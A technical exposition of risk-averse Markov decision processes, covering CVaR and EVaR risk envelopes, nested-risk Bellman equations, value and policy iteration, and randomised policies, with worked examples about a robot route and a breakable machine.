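If $P(s'|s,a) = 0$, then $q(s') = 0$ whatever the factor $\xi(s')$. The adversary can make a possible transition more or less likely, but can't create a new one. In technical terms, $q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Since the factor of an impossible next state has no effect, Ding and Feinberg set it to zero in *CVaR Optimization for MDPs*.

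No factor can exceed $1/P(s'|s,a)$, because the reweighted probability $q(s')$ is at most 1. If $P(s'|s,a) = 1$, the only possible factor for $s'$ is 1, and the risk of the step is $V(s')$ under every coherent measure. Risk aversion therefore makes a difference only when the transition is random.

This becomes a practical problem when the model is an estimate. Suppose an engineer estimates the probabilities for the robot's shortcut from 20 trial trips. If the true probability of a crash is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none of the trips ends in a crash. The estimated crash probability is then 0, and even the worst-case measure gives the shortcut a risk of 10, the cost of a delay. The long route costs 15, so the shortcut has the lower risk under every coherent measure built on this estimate, however small $\alpha$ is.

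EVaR is also very sensitive to whether a transition is rare or impossible. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR can raise a probability of 0.001 to at most 0.005, whereas EVaR can raise it to about 0.32. If the modeled probability is 0 instead, both measures leave it at 0. Anyone who plans with EVaR should decide with some care which transitions are possible.

One remedy is to measure the divergence in the other direction. Let $f$ be the observed frequencies. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a likelihood model that admits every distribution $q$ with

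$$\sum_{s'} f(s') \log\frac{f(s')}{q(s')} \le \beta,$$

which means every distribution under which the observed data are not too improbable. A next state with $f(s') = 0$ adds nothing to this sum, so $q$ can give it some probability. For the 20 trips without a crash, a limit of $\beta = 0.1$ admits every $q$ that makes the data at least $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely as the best-fitting estimate does. The crash probability can then rise to $1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$. The highest mean cost over this set still satisfies the four conditions for coherence, but it is no longer a reweighting of the estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui also allow a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary trips of each kind to the data. That keeps the reweighting form, since every transition then has a positive estimated probability.

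### The envelope changes with the action and the policy

The adversary's options depend on the action because $P(\cdot|s,a)$ does. At the junction, the adversary can choose from a set of densities if the robot takes the shortcut, but has only one if it takes the long route.

Policies that pick their actions at random raise a further question, namely whether the density may reweight the decision maker's own randomness. Tamar and colleagues let it do so. They first average the transition probabilities over the actions that the policy $\pi$ might take,

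$$P_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a),$$

and build the envelope from the result.

*On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with a small problem. One action costs 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and another always costs 0.5. A policy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, and the risk measure is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$. The averaged probabilities are 0.4 for a cost of 1, 0.5 for a cost of 0.5 and 0.1 for no cost, which gives a CVaR of $(0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9$. If the envelope applies to each action separately, the CVaRs are 1 and 0.5, which average to 0.75. The averaged version gives a higher value because its adversary can also change the coin's probabilities, and it picks the risky action with probability 0.8.

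Under CVaR, the averaged version gives a risk at least as high as the other version. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is a minimum over $t$ of expressions that are linear in the probabilities, so its value for a mixture of distributions is at least the average of its values for the parts. The same argument works for EVaR. Randomizing between actions therefore can't reduce the risk of a step below that of the best single action. The two versions agree when the policy picks one action with certainty.

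Unlike the mean, the risk is also not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the maximisation over an envelope that depends on the policy.

### A general form for the envelope

Tamar and colleagues wanted a single method for all coherent measures, so they assumed that the envelope has the form

$$\mathcal{U}(P) = \Big\{ \xi \ge 0 \;:\; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s') = 1,\ \ g_e(\xi,P) = 0 \text{ for all } e,\ \ f_i(\xi,P) \le 0 \text{ for all } i \Big\},$$

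with finitely many functions $g_e$ and $f_i$, and imposed three requirements on these functions.

*Each $g_e$ is affine in $\xi$, and each $f_i$ is convex in $\xi$.* These requirements make the envelope convex. The inner problem then maximises a linear function over a convex set, so any local maximum is global and standard solvers can find it. Every coherent risk measure has a convex envelope, so requiring convexity excludes none of them. The assumption adds only that the constraints can be written explicitly.

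*Some density is strictly feasible*, meaning that it satisfies every inequality constraint with strict inequality. For CVaR and EVaR with $\alpha < 1$, the constant density 1 does. Under this requirement, known as Slater's condition, each constraint can be replaced with a penalty for violating it, set by a Lagrange multiplier, without changing the maximum. The search for the EVaR density below depends on such a multiplier. At $\alpha = 1$ the condition fails, because the EVaR envelope contains only the density 1, whose divergence equals the upper bound of 0. The penalized formula then approaches the mean as the multiplier goes to infinity, but no finite multiplier attains it unless all next states have the same value.

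*Each $g_e$ and $f_i$ is smooth in $P$*, meaning twice differentiable with first derivatives below a fixed bound. Smoothness matters when $P$ changes, for example when a learning program adjusts its policy and must compute how fast the risk changes in response. It also matters when frequencies from a sample replace $P$, because the estimated risk should converge to the true one as the sample grows. Solving the inner problem for a known $P$ doesn't require it. The requirement excludes, for example, a measure equal to the value of the most likely next state. This measure is coherent for any fixed $P$, but its envelope jumps when two next states swap places as the most likely.

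According to Tamar and colleagues, the assumption holds for CVaR, mean-semideviation and spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. For CVaR, smoothness is immediate because the cap $1/\alpha$ doesn't involve $P$. They don't list EVaR, whose constraint has derivative $\xi(s')\log\xi(s')$ with respect to $P(s')$. Since $\xi(s')$ can be as large as $1/P(s')$, EVaR satisfies the assumption only as long as the probabilities of the possible transitions stay bounded away from zero.

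### Finding the worst density for CVaR

Under CVaR, the adversary has one unit of probability to hand out and can give next state $s'$ at most $P(s'|s,a)/\alpha$. The best strategy is to sort the next states by value and fill them up from the highest. For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$:

1. The crash, with value 100, can take up to $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. It receives all of that, so its density is 5.
2. The delay, with value 10, could take up to $0.2/0.2 = 1$. Only 0.5 is left, so its density is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$.
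3. Nothing is left for the arrival on time, so its density is 0.

These densities give the same risk as before, 55. No other density in the envelope gives a higher risk, because any change would move probability from a state with a higher value to one with a lower value.

If it had the option, the robot should choose a guaranteed cost of 20 over the shortcut, although the shortcut's mean cost is only 12. For $\alpha \ge 0.3$, the shortcut's CVaR is $12/\alpha$, so the planner switches to the shortcut when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.6.

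*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same procedure for rewards. It takes the part of each transition probability that belongs to the worst $\alpha$ portion of next states and divides it by $\alpha$. It also shows how these parts shift when changing values reorder the next states. For example, if a new repair service cut the cost of a crash from 100 to 5, a delay would become the worst outcome. The density would be 5 for a delay and 0 for everything else, and the risk would fall to 10. The planner therefore has to find the worst density again every time the value function changes.

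Sorting $K$ possible next states takes about $K \log K$ operations, and raising their probabilities to the limits in that order takes another $K$. If the cost of a step doesn't depend on the next state, every state and action uses the same list of values $V$, so it needs sorting only once. After that, each CVaR takes about as long to compute as a mean.

### Finding the worst density for EVaR

The EVaR constraint ties all the factors together, so filling up from the top doesn't work. The one-variable formula for EVaR avoids the problem. With $\lambda = 1/t$ and the next-state values as costs, it becomes

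$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ \lambda \log \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, e^{V(s')/\lambda} + \lambda \log(1/\alpha) \Big\}.$$

*Robust Dynamic Programming* has the same formula for rewards. The variable $\lambda$ is the adversary's price per unit of divergence, and every price gives an upper bound on the EVaR. At a given price, the adversary's best distribution is the one found for the entropic risk measure with $\theta = 1/\lambda$:

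$$q(s') \propto P(s'|s,a)\, e^{V(s')/\lambda}.$$

The problem started with one unknown for every next state and now has a single unknown, $\lambda$. The function inside the infimum is convex, so bisection can find the minimum:

1. If the next states with the highest value have a total probability of $\alpha$ or more, stop. The risk is that highest value.
2. Otherwise pick a $\lambda$, calculate $q$, and calculate its divergence from $P$.
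3. If the divergence is above $\log(1/\alpha)$, the price is too low. If it is below, the price is too high. Halve the interval accordingly and repeat.

For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$, the target divergence is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. A Lagrange multiplier of 20 gives a divergence of 1.92 and a multiplier of 25 gives 1.53, and the search between them settles near 24.1. There $q$ is about 0.86 for the crash, 0.04 for the delay and 0.09 for the arrival on time, and the risk is 86.8. The search doesn't need to be very precise, since the upper bound is 87.5 at a multiplier of 20 and already 86.9 at 25. The exponentials may overflow in a program unless the highest value is first subtracted from every value.

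Each trial value of the multiplier requires one pass through the next states. *Robust Dynamic Programming* bounds the number of halvings by a logarithm that depends mainly on the spread of the values divided by the desired accuracy. For the shortcut, a spread of 100 and an accuracy of 0.01 give 13 halvings. Nilim and El Ghaoui also find a computing time proportional to $K$ times such a logarithm, and conclude that this protection comes "at practically no extra computing cost". That is fair for moderate accuracy, but a factor of 13 matters in a large problem. Errors also add up over the steps, so they solve each inner problem to an accuracy of $\varepsilon/N$ to keep the total error over $N$ steps to at most $\varepsilon$.

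### Other measures and larger programmes

Some measures don't require a search for the worst density. For mean-semideviation, it depends only on which next states have a value above the mean, so one pass over the next states computes the mean and a second computes the risk.

The Rényi measure of order 2, with the constraint $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] \le 1/\alpha$, is nearly as simple. The standard deviation of $\xi$ is at most $\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

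$$\mathbb{E}[\xi V] - \mathbb{E}[V] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi - 1)(V - \mathbb{E}[V])\big] \le \sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}\;\mathrm{SD}(V).$$

Equality holds when $\xi - 1$ is proportional to $V - \mathbb{E}[V]$. The risk is therefore the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as long as this density has no negative values. If some of its values would be negative, the worst density is instead zero for the next states with the lowest values, and the cutoff can be found by sorting the next states by value.

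The table lists the worst densities for the shortcut, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 1$. The last column shows how the work grows with the number of possible next states $K$ and the accuracy $\varepsilon$.

| Measure | On time | Delay | Crash | Risk | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | $K$ |
| Mean-semideviation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 20.8 | $K$ |
| CVaR | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 55 | $K \log K$ |
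| Rényi order 2 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 6.95 | 71.2 | $K \log K$ |
| EVaR | 0.14 | 0.21 | 8.64 | 86.8 | $K \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | $K$ |

CVaR gives the good outcomes no probability, while EVaR and the Rényi measure always leave them some here. CVaR may therefore rate two actions as equal when they differ only in their good outcomes.

For any other envelope of the general form, a convex solver can find the worst density. The programme has one variable for each possible next state, so it is small when each action leads to only a few states, as in most models of a robot moving around a map. It can take much longer to solve if an action can lead almost anywhere. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) compares one limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence with several limits at once, which is an intersection of EVaR-type envelopes. With one limit,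 bisection takes time proportional to $K \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $K$ is the number of next states. With several, bisection on a single dual variable no longer works, and an interior-point method needs time proportional to $K^{3.5}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided that the limits are far fewer than the states. For 1,000 next states, the ratio between these bounds is about 30 million. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but anyone combining several constraints should first check that the solver is fast enough to run for every state and action.

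If a single divergence budget covers all the actions at a state, the adversary has to divide it among them, and the inner problems for the different actions are no longer separate. In terms of costs, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) picks a target $\theta$, finds for each action the smallest divergence that raises the mean cost to $\theta$, and checks whether the sum of these divergences fits the budget. Bisection on $\theta$ then gives the value of the state. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) shows that for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, finding the smallest divergence for one action is again a search over one variable. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, one update of all the values takes time proportional to $S^2 A \log A$, apart from logarithmic factors for the accuracy.

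Sharing the budget also makes the adversary weaker. Suppose the robot can choose between two identical shortcuts. If the adversary has a divergence budget of $\log 5$ for each, the risk is 86.8 whichever the robot takes. If the adversary has $\log 5$ for both together, its best choice is to split the budget equally, and the risk falls to 63.0.

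## How do one-step risk envelopes lead to a Bellman equation, and how is it solved?

The one-step risk scores a single transition. Nested risk scores a whole trajectory by applying the one-step risk again at every step, to the next cost plus the risk still to come. Write $\rho_{s,a}(V)$ for the one-step risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the next states have values $V$, which is the highest mean of $V$ under any density in the envelope $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$. The nested risk of a policy that starts in $s_0$ and takes the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ is then

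$$c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\rho_{s_0,a_0}\Big( c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\rho_{s_1,a_1}\big( c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big)\Big).$$

With a finite horizon one evaluates this from the innermost bracket outwards.

The risk measure at each step could depend on the whole history. For example, a planner might become more cautious after a loss. The risk still to come from a state would then depend on the route to that state, and no function $V(s)$ could record it. Çavuş and Ruszczyński, in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, call this the fundamental difficulty of the nested formula, and they build on the solution that Ruszczyński published in 2010. His Markov risk measures take as inputs the values of the next states, the current state and the transition probabilities, so they depend on the past only through the current state. The envelopes $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ define risk measures of this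 form. The degree of caution can still vary from state to state, so a robot could use a smaller $\alpha$ beside a staircase than in an empty corridor.

A risk score for a trajectory must be nested if it meets four conditions. Zero costs have zero risk, higher costs never have lower risk, and the current cost simply adds to the risk of the rest. The score is also time consistent, meaning that if two plans cost the same now, and one has no more risk than the other from the next step on, whatever happens in between, then it has no more risk now. Ruszczyński proved this result, and *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* restates it. Suppose we replace all the costs after the current step with a single payment at the next step, equal to their risk at that point. The payment and the costs it replaces have the same risk at the next step, so by time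 consistency, applied in both directions, they have the same risk now. The risk now is therefore the current cost plus a one-step risk of the next step's risk.

### From the last step backwards

Suppose the process stops after $H$ steps, and let $V_H(s)$ be the final cost of ending in state $s$. For the earlier steps, define

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V_{t+1}(s') \Big\}.$$

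This is the risk-averse Bellman equation for a finite horizon. Its solution $V_t(s)$ is the lowest nested risk that any policy, including a history-dependent one, can achieve from $s$ at step $t$.

The proof is by backward induction. The claim holds at the end, where there are no actions left to choose. Suppose it holds at step $t+1$, and consider any policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. For every possible next state $s'$, the policy's remaining risk is at least $V_{t+1}(s')$. By monotonicity, its risk at step $t$ is then at least $c(s,a) + \gamma\rho_{s,a}(V_{t+1})$, which is at least $V_t(s)$. A policy that takes the minimising action now and acts optimally afterwards achieves $V_t(s)$. At each step, the expression in braces depends only on $s$ and $a$, so the best action depends only on the current state and the step number.

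This argument uses only one of the four coherence conditions, monotonicity, and fails without it. Suppose a robot's first move leads to one of four states with equal probability. The rest of the trip costs 2, 3 and 4 in three of them, and in the fourth the robot can choose to finish at a cost of 1 or 2. The two resulting plans have the same costs as the two controllers compared earlier. Backward induction picks the cost of 1, so it misses the plan that minimizes the mean plus the variance, which is not monotone and is lower when the robot finishes at a cost of 2.

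Translation invariance determines the form of the Bellman equation because it makes the risk of the present cost $c(s,a)$ plus the future value equal to $c(s,a)$ plus the risk of the future value. Convexity and positive homogeneity are needed only to write the risk as a maximum over an envelope.

If the envelope contains the density 1, as it does for CVaR, EVaR and mean-semideviation, the nested risk of a policy is never below its expected total cost. This follows from the same backward argument, because at each step the maximum over the envelope is at least the expectation.

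### Why repeated substitution converges

With an infinite horizon the step number disappears and the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

Let $TV$ be the function that the right-hand side produces from a guess $V$. Two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state satisfy $V \le W + d$. Monotonicity and translation invariance give

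$$\rho_{s,a}(V) \le \rho_{s,a}(W + d) = \rho_{s,a}(W) + d.$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$, adding $c(s,a)$ and minimising over actions gives $TV \le TW + \gamma d$. Exchanging $V$ and $W$ gives $TW \le TV + \gamma d$, so $TV$ and $TW$ differ by at most $\gamma d$. Another way to see this is that the reweighted probabilities sum to one whichever $\xi$ the adversary picks, so reweighting cannot turn a difference of $d$ between the guesses into more than $d$.

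The operator $T$ is therefore a contraction with factor $\gamma$, as in the risk-neutral case, so exactly one function $V$ satisfies the equation. Value iteration, which applies $T$ repeatedly to any starting guess, converges to $V$. After $k$ rounds, the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial one.

It remains to show that $V$ is the best achievable nested risk. Let $\pi$ be a stationary policy that takes a minimising action in every state. Replacing the minimum in the Bellman equation with the action chosen by $\pi$ makes the right-hand side another contraction, whose only fixed point is the nested risk of $\pi$. Since $\pi$ attains the minimum, $V$ is also a fixed point, so the nested risk of $\pi$ is $V$.

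For any other policy, with or without memory, the first action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies $V(s) \le c(s,a) + \gamma\rho_{s,a}(V)$. Applying this inequality $n$ times, each time to the $V$ inside the risk, shows that $V(s)$ is at most the nested risk of the policy's first $n$ steps with $V$ as the final cost. Replacing this final cost with zero changes the nested risk by at most $\gamma^n$ times the largest absolute value of $V$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so no policy has a nested risk below $V(s)$.

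### A machine that can break

Suppose a machine is either good or broken. The owner of a good machine can run it for free, with probability 0.1 that it breaks before the next step, or pay 1 to service it, which keeps it good. A broken machine costs 10 to repair and is good at the next step. The discount factor is 0.9.

For an owner who cares only about the mean, always running gives

$$V(\text{good}) = 0.9\,\big(0.9\,V(\text{good}) + 0.1\,V(\text{broken})\big), \qquad V(\text{broken}) = 10 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}),$$

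so $V(\text{good}) = 0.9/0.109 \approx 8.26$. Always servicing costs $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Running is better.

Under nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the densities can be as large as 2. A broken machine is the worse next state, so the adversary doubles the probability of a breakdown to 0.2. The nested risk of always running rises to $1.8/0.118 \approx 15.25$. The outcome of servicing is certain, so it still costs 10 and is now the better choice. In general, always running has a nested risk of $9/(\alpha + 0.09)$ for $\alpha \ge 0.1$, which equals 10 at $\alpha = 0.81$. The owner should run the machine if $\alpha$ is above 0.81 and service it if $\alpha$ is lower.

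Comparing costs at a single step gives the same level. If the owner always services a good machine, a broken one has a value of $10 + 0.9\cdot 10 = 19$, which is 9 more than a good one. A breakdown therefore costs an extra 8.1 after discounting. Servicing costs 1 and prevents this loss, so it is worthwhile when the reweighted probability of a breakdown, $0.1/\alpha$, exceeds $1/8.1$.

The table below shows value iteration at $\alpha = 0.5$, starting from zero. The "Run" and "Service" columns give the bracketed quantity for each action in the good state, and the smaller one becomes that state's new value.

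| Round | Run | Service | $V(\text{good})$ | $V(\text{broken})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 11.71 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 15.13 |
| Limit | 10.62 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

In round 2, for instance, running has a risk of $0.9\,(0.8\cdot 0 + 0.2\cdot 10) = 1.8$. Running has the lower risk only in round 1, when the initial guess still assigns no risk to a breakdown. From round 2 on, the table gives the right action in every row, although the values are far from their limits.

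From that round on, the error in both states is exactly $10 \cdot 0.9^{k-1}$ after $k$ rounds, so it falls below 0.01 after 67 rounds. We can also bound the error without knowing the limit, because the contraction property implies that after each round it is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change made in that round. The values change by 0.43 between rounds 9 and 10, so the bound after round 10 is nine times this, or 3.87, which equals the true error here.

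In the limit row, running the machine once and servicing it ever after has a nested risk of 10.62, while always running it has a nested risk of 15.25. The Bellman equation compares single deviations, and a deviation that looks only slightly worse when made once can be much worse when repeated at every step.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration takes fewer, larger steps. It computes the nested risk of a fixed policy exactly, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

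If the owner starts with a policy of always running the machine, the values at $\alpha = 0.5$ are 15.25 for a good machine and 23.73 for a broken one. Servicing a good machine once would cost $1 + 0.9 \cdot 15.25 = 14.73$, which is less than 15.25, so the owner switches to servicing. The new values are 10 and 19. Running would now cost 10.62, so servicing remains the best action and the procedure stops after two evaluations.

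Çavuş and Ruszczyński use this procedure in their existence proof, and the argument again relies on monotonicity. Let $v$ be the nested risk of the current policy and $\pi'$ the improved one. By construction, using $\pi'$ for one step and the old policy afterwards has a risk of $Tv \le v$. Using $\pi'$ for a second step cannot raise the risk, because by monotonicity a lower risk at the second step cannot increase the risk at the first. The same holds for any number of steps, so the nested risk of $\pi'$ is at most $Tv$. Each round of policy iteration therefore lowers the values at least as much as a round of value iteration from the same starting point would. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many stationary policies, and each change strictly lowers the value of at least one state, so the procedure ends with an optimal policy.

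Evaluating a policy is harder than in the risk-neutral case, where it means solving one system of linear equations, because the worst densities and the values depend on each other. One can fix the densities, solve the linear system, find the worst densities for the resulting values, and repeat. The values never fall from one round to the next. For CVaR, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, because the worst density can always be chosen from the finitely many corners of the envelope. For the policy of always running, the original probabilities give values of 8.26 and 17.43. The worst density for these values doubles the breakdown probability, which raises the values to 15.25 and 23.73. The worst density then stays the same, so the procedure stops.

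### When the model is slightly wrong

Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, study how much a small modeling error can change the solution. They represent the costs, the transition probabilities, the available actions and the decision maker's attitude to risk with one parameter. If all of these and the risk measure vary continuously with the parameter, so does the optimal value. Under stronger conditions, they bound the change in the optimal value by a constant times the change in the parameter.

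The machine example shows what this guarantee covers. As $\alpha$ falls from 1, the optimal value rises smoothly from 8.26 to 10 and then stays there, but the best action switches abruptly from running to servicing at $\alpha = 0.81$. The switch does little harm near that point because both actions have about the same nested risk. Larger errors can do more harm. At $\alpha = 0.5$, running is best only if the probability of a breakdown is below about 0.062. An owner who estimates it at 0.05 will therefore choose to run the machine, but if the true probability is 0.1, this choice has a nested risk of 15.25 instead of 10. The CVaR envelope also magnifies errors when it reweights probabilities, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ an error of 0.05 in the probability of the worst state becomes an error of 0.1 in its reweighted probability.

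### What the theory assumes

With finitely many states and actions, the results above need only a monotone, translation-invariant Markov risk measure and a discount factor below 1. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove a more general version for Borel spaces, which also allow continuous states and actions, such as the position of a vehicle or the level of a reservoir.

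When there is a continuum of actions, there may be no best one. For example, if the actions are all the numbers above 0 and each action's cost is the number itself, another action always costs less. Bäuerle and Glauner therefore assume that the set of available actions is compact in every state and varies suitably with the state, that the next state depends continuously on the present state and action, and that costs are lower semicontinuous, meaning that where a cost jumps it takes the lower value. They also assume that the risk measure is lower semicontinuous in a suitable sense. Every state then has a minimising action, and these actions can be chosen so that the resulting policy is measurable, which is necessary for the probabilities to be well defined. If the state is a single number, and costs and transitions both increase with it, the transitions may have jumps too.

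Çavuş and Ruszczyński make similar assumptions, but they work with the envelope directly and require that it not shrink suddenly when the state or the transition probabilities change slightly. They also correct the finite-horizon theorem in Ruszczyński's 2010 paper by adding a missing measurability condition on the sets of actions and missing assumptions about the joint continuity of transitions and costs. These conditions don't affect problems with finitely many states and actions.

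If costs are bounded, the risk measure doesn't have to be coherent. Bäuerle and Glauner show that it only needs to be monotone and translation-invariant, assign zero risk to zero cost, and satisfy the semicontinuity condition. The entropic risk measure meets these requirements, and so does VaR, for which they prove semicontinuity. If a measure isn't positively homogeneous, as with the entropic one, $\gamma\rho(V)$ and $\rho(\gamma V)$ can differ. Bäuerle and Glauner use $\rho(\gamma V)$, but $T$ contracts by $\gamma$ either way.

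A risk measure can have a valid Bellman equation and still be a poor measure. Nested VaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ ignores the worst 20% of outcomes at each step, which includes a machine breakdown with probability 0.1. The owner therefore assigns a risk of 0 to running the machine and never services it.

When costs are unbounded, the largest difference between two guesses may be infinite, so Bäuerle and Glauner measure differences relative to a function $b(s) \ge 1$ that grows with the costs. Suppose the risk of $b$ at the next state is at most $m$ times $b$ at the current state, so that $\rho_{s,a}(b) \le m\,b(s)$. For a coherent measure, $\rho_{s,a}(V) - \rho_{s,a}(W) \le \rho_{s,a}(|V - W|)$, which is at most $d\,m\,b(s)$ if $|V - W| \le d\,b$ everywhere. The operator $T$ then contracts relative differences by a factor of $\gamma m$, and the theory still holds if $\gamma m < 1$.

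The growth factor $m$ depends on the risk measure as well as on the process. Suppose the cost at each step equals the current debt, which grows by half with probability 0.1 and shrinks by a tenth otherwise. The debt is multiplied by 0.96 on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the expected total cost is about 7.4 times the initial debt. Under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary raises the probability of growth to 0.5, and the risk-adjusted factor is $0.5 \cdot 1.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 1.2$. After discounting, this factor is 1.08, which is above 1, so the nested risk is infinite.

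### Problems without discounting

Many tasks end by themselves, such as a trip to a destination, and there is then no natural reason to discount. In the risk-neutral theory it is enough that the expected time to the end is finite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński show with a simple chain that nested risk needs more. The process costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.5, so the expected total is 2. Nested CVaR gives the equation

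$$J = 1 + \min\Big(1, \frac{1}{2\alpha}\Big) J,$$

since the adversary can raise the probability of continuing from 0.5 to $0.5/\alpha$. For $\alpha > 0.5$ the solution is $J = 2\alpha/(2\alpha - 1)$, which is 6 at $\alpha = 0.6$. For $\alpha \le 0.5$ the adversary can make sure that the process never ends, and the nested risk is infinite. Mean-semideviation gives $4/(2-\kappa)$, which is finite for every weight $\kappa$ up to 1.

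A model is called risk-transient if, roughly, the expected time to the end stays bounded whichever permitted densities the adversary picks at each step. (In general, the time spent in each state is weighted by a function like $b$.) If this holds uniformly over all policies, the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 1$ and a value of 0 at the end has exactly one suitable solution, and a stationary policy is optimal. Since $\gamma = 1$ provides no contraction, the proof instead shows that costs far in the future contribute vanishingly little to the nested risk, because under every permitted reweighting the process has almost certainly ended by then.

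As an illustration, Çavuş and Ruszczyński solve a classic problem of selling an asset. A new offer $S$ arrives at every step, independently of the earlier ones. The owner can accept the highest offer so far or pay $c_0$ to wait for another. A risk-neutral owner accepts the first offer at or above the level $x$ at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(S - x, 0)] = c_0.$$

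The same rule holds under nested risk, with the lowest expected gain over the envelope replacing the mean. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and waiting costs 2. The risk-neutral owner holds out for 80. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary puts all the probability on offers below 50, and the threshold falls to about 36. The drop is large for a moderate $\alpha$ because the owner assumes a below-average offer at every step.

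### Does it help to toss a coin?

So far every policy has been deterministic. This is no restriction if the risk measure applies separately to each action and the results are then averaged, because an average is never below its smallest term. Çavuş and Ruszczyński instead let the adversary also reweight the policy's action probabilities, and a mixture of actions could then in principle be better than any single action.

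With CVaR, randomising between actions never brings the risk of a step below that of the best single action, by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Because the Bellman equation is solved one step at a time, a deterministic policy is therefore optimal for the whole problem.

In an earlier version of the paper, Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) prove the same for every measure of the form

$$\rho(Z) = \inf_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[t + G(Z - t)\big],$$

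where $G$ is a convex and non-decreasing function with $G(0) = 0$ and a slope of 1 at zero (or a kink there whose slopes include 1). These measures are known as optimized certainty equivalents. CVaR is the case $G(z) = \max(z,0)/\alpha$. Any weighted average of the mean and one CVaR also has this form, and with finitely many outcomes so does the entropic risk measure, with $G(z) = (e^{\theta z} - 1)/\theta$.

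Mean-semideviation doesn't have this form, and under it a mixture of actions can have strictly lower risk than any single action. Suppose action A costs 5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, while action B costs 0 with probability 0.64 and 10 with probability 0.36. With $\kappa = 1$, the risk of A is $5.5 + 0.45 = 5.95$ and that of B is $3.6 + 2.30 = 5.90$. A policy that picks B with probability 0.25 has a mean cost of 5.025 and an average excess over the mean of 0.82, so its risk is 5.85. Mixing in B lowers the mean, but the mean stays just above 5, so A's most common cost still doesn't count as an excess.

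Çavuş and Ruszczyński find the same effect in a simplified model of organ transplants. Each month, a patient can wait, which gains a month of life but carries a 0.118% risk of death, or have a transplant, which is fatal with a probability of about 9% but otherwise brings a long life. They chose these probabilities for illustration only. Waiting maximises expected life. Under mean-semideviation with $\kappa = 1$, the best deterministic policy is an immediate transplant, but the best policy overall is to choose at random each month, waiting with probability 0.9873 and having the transplant with probability 0.0127.

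With the paper's numbers, the randomised policy is worth about 427.6 months of certain life, only slightly more than the 424.7 for an immediate transplant and 424.0 for waiting indefinitely. Çavuş and Ruszczyński call the conclusion paradoxical and hard to accept in a medical setting. A patient whose draw selects the transplant also now faces a prospect worth 424.7 months and would prefer to draw again, so the randomised policy is optimal only for someone who can commit to following the result of the draw.

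## Can the risk-averse Bellman equation be solved from samples?

Value iteration and policy iteration need the transition probabilities. A learning program often doesn't know them. It takes action $a$ in state $s$, pays the cost, sees one next state $s'$, and has to improve its estimates from that. The usual estimate is the Q-factor $Q(s,a)$, the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In the risk-neutral case, the program corrects it after every transition with a small step size $\eta$:

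$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

For given Q-factors, the first two terms in the bracket are an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The errors average to zero over $s'$ and so cancel over many updates.

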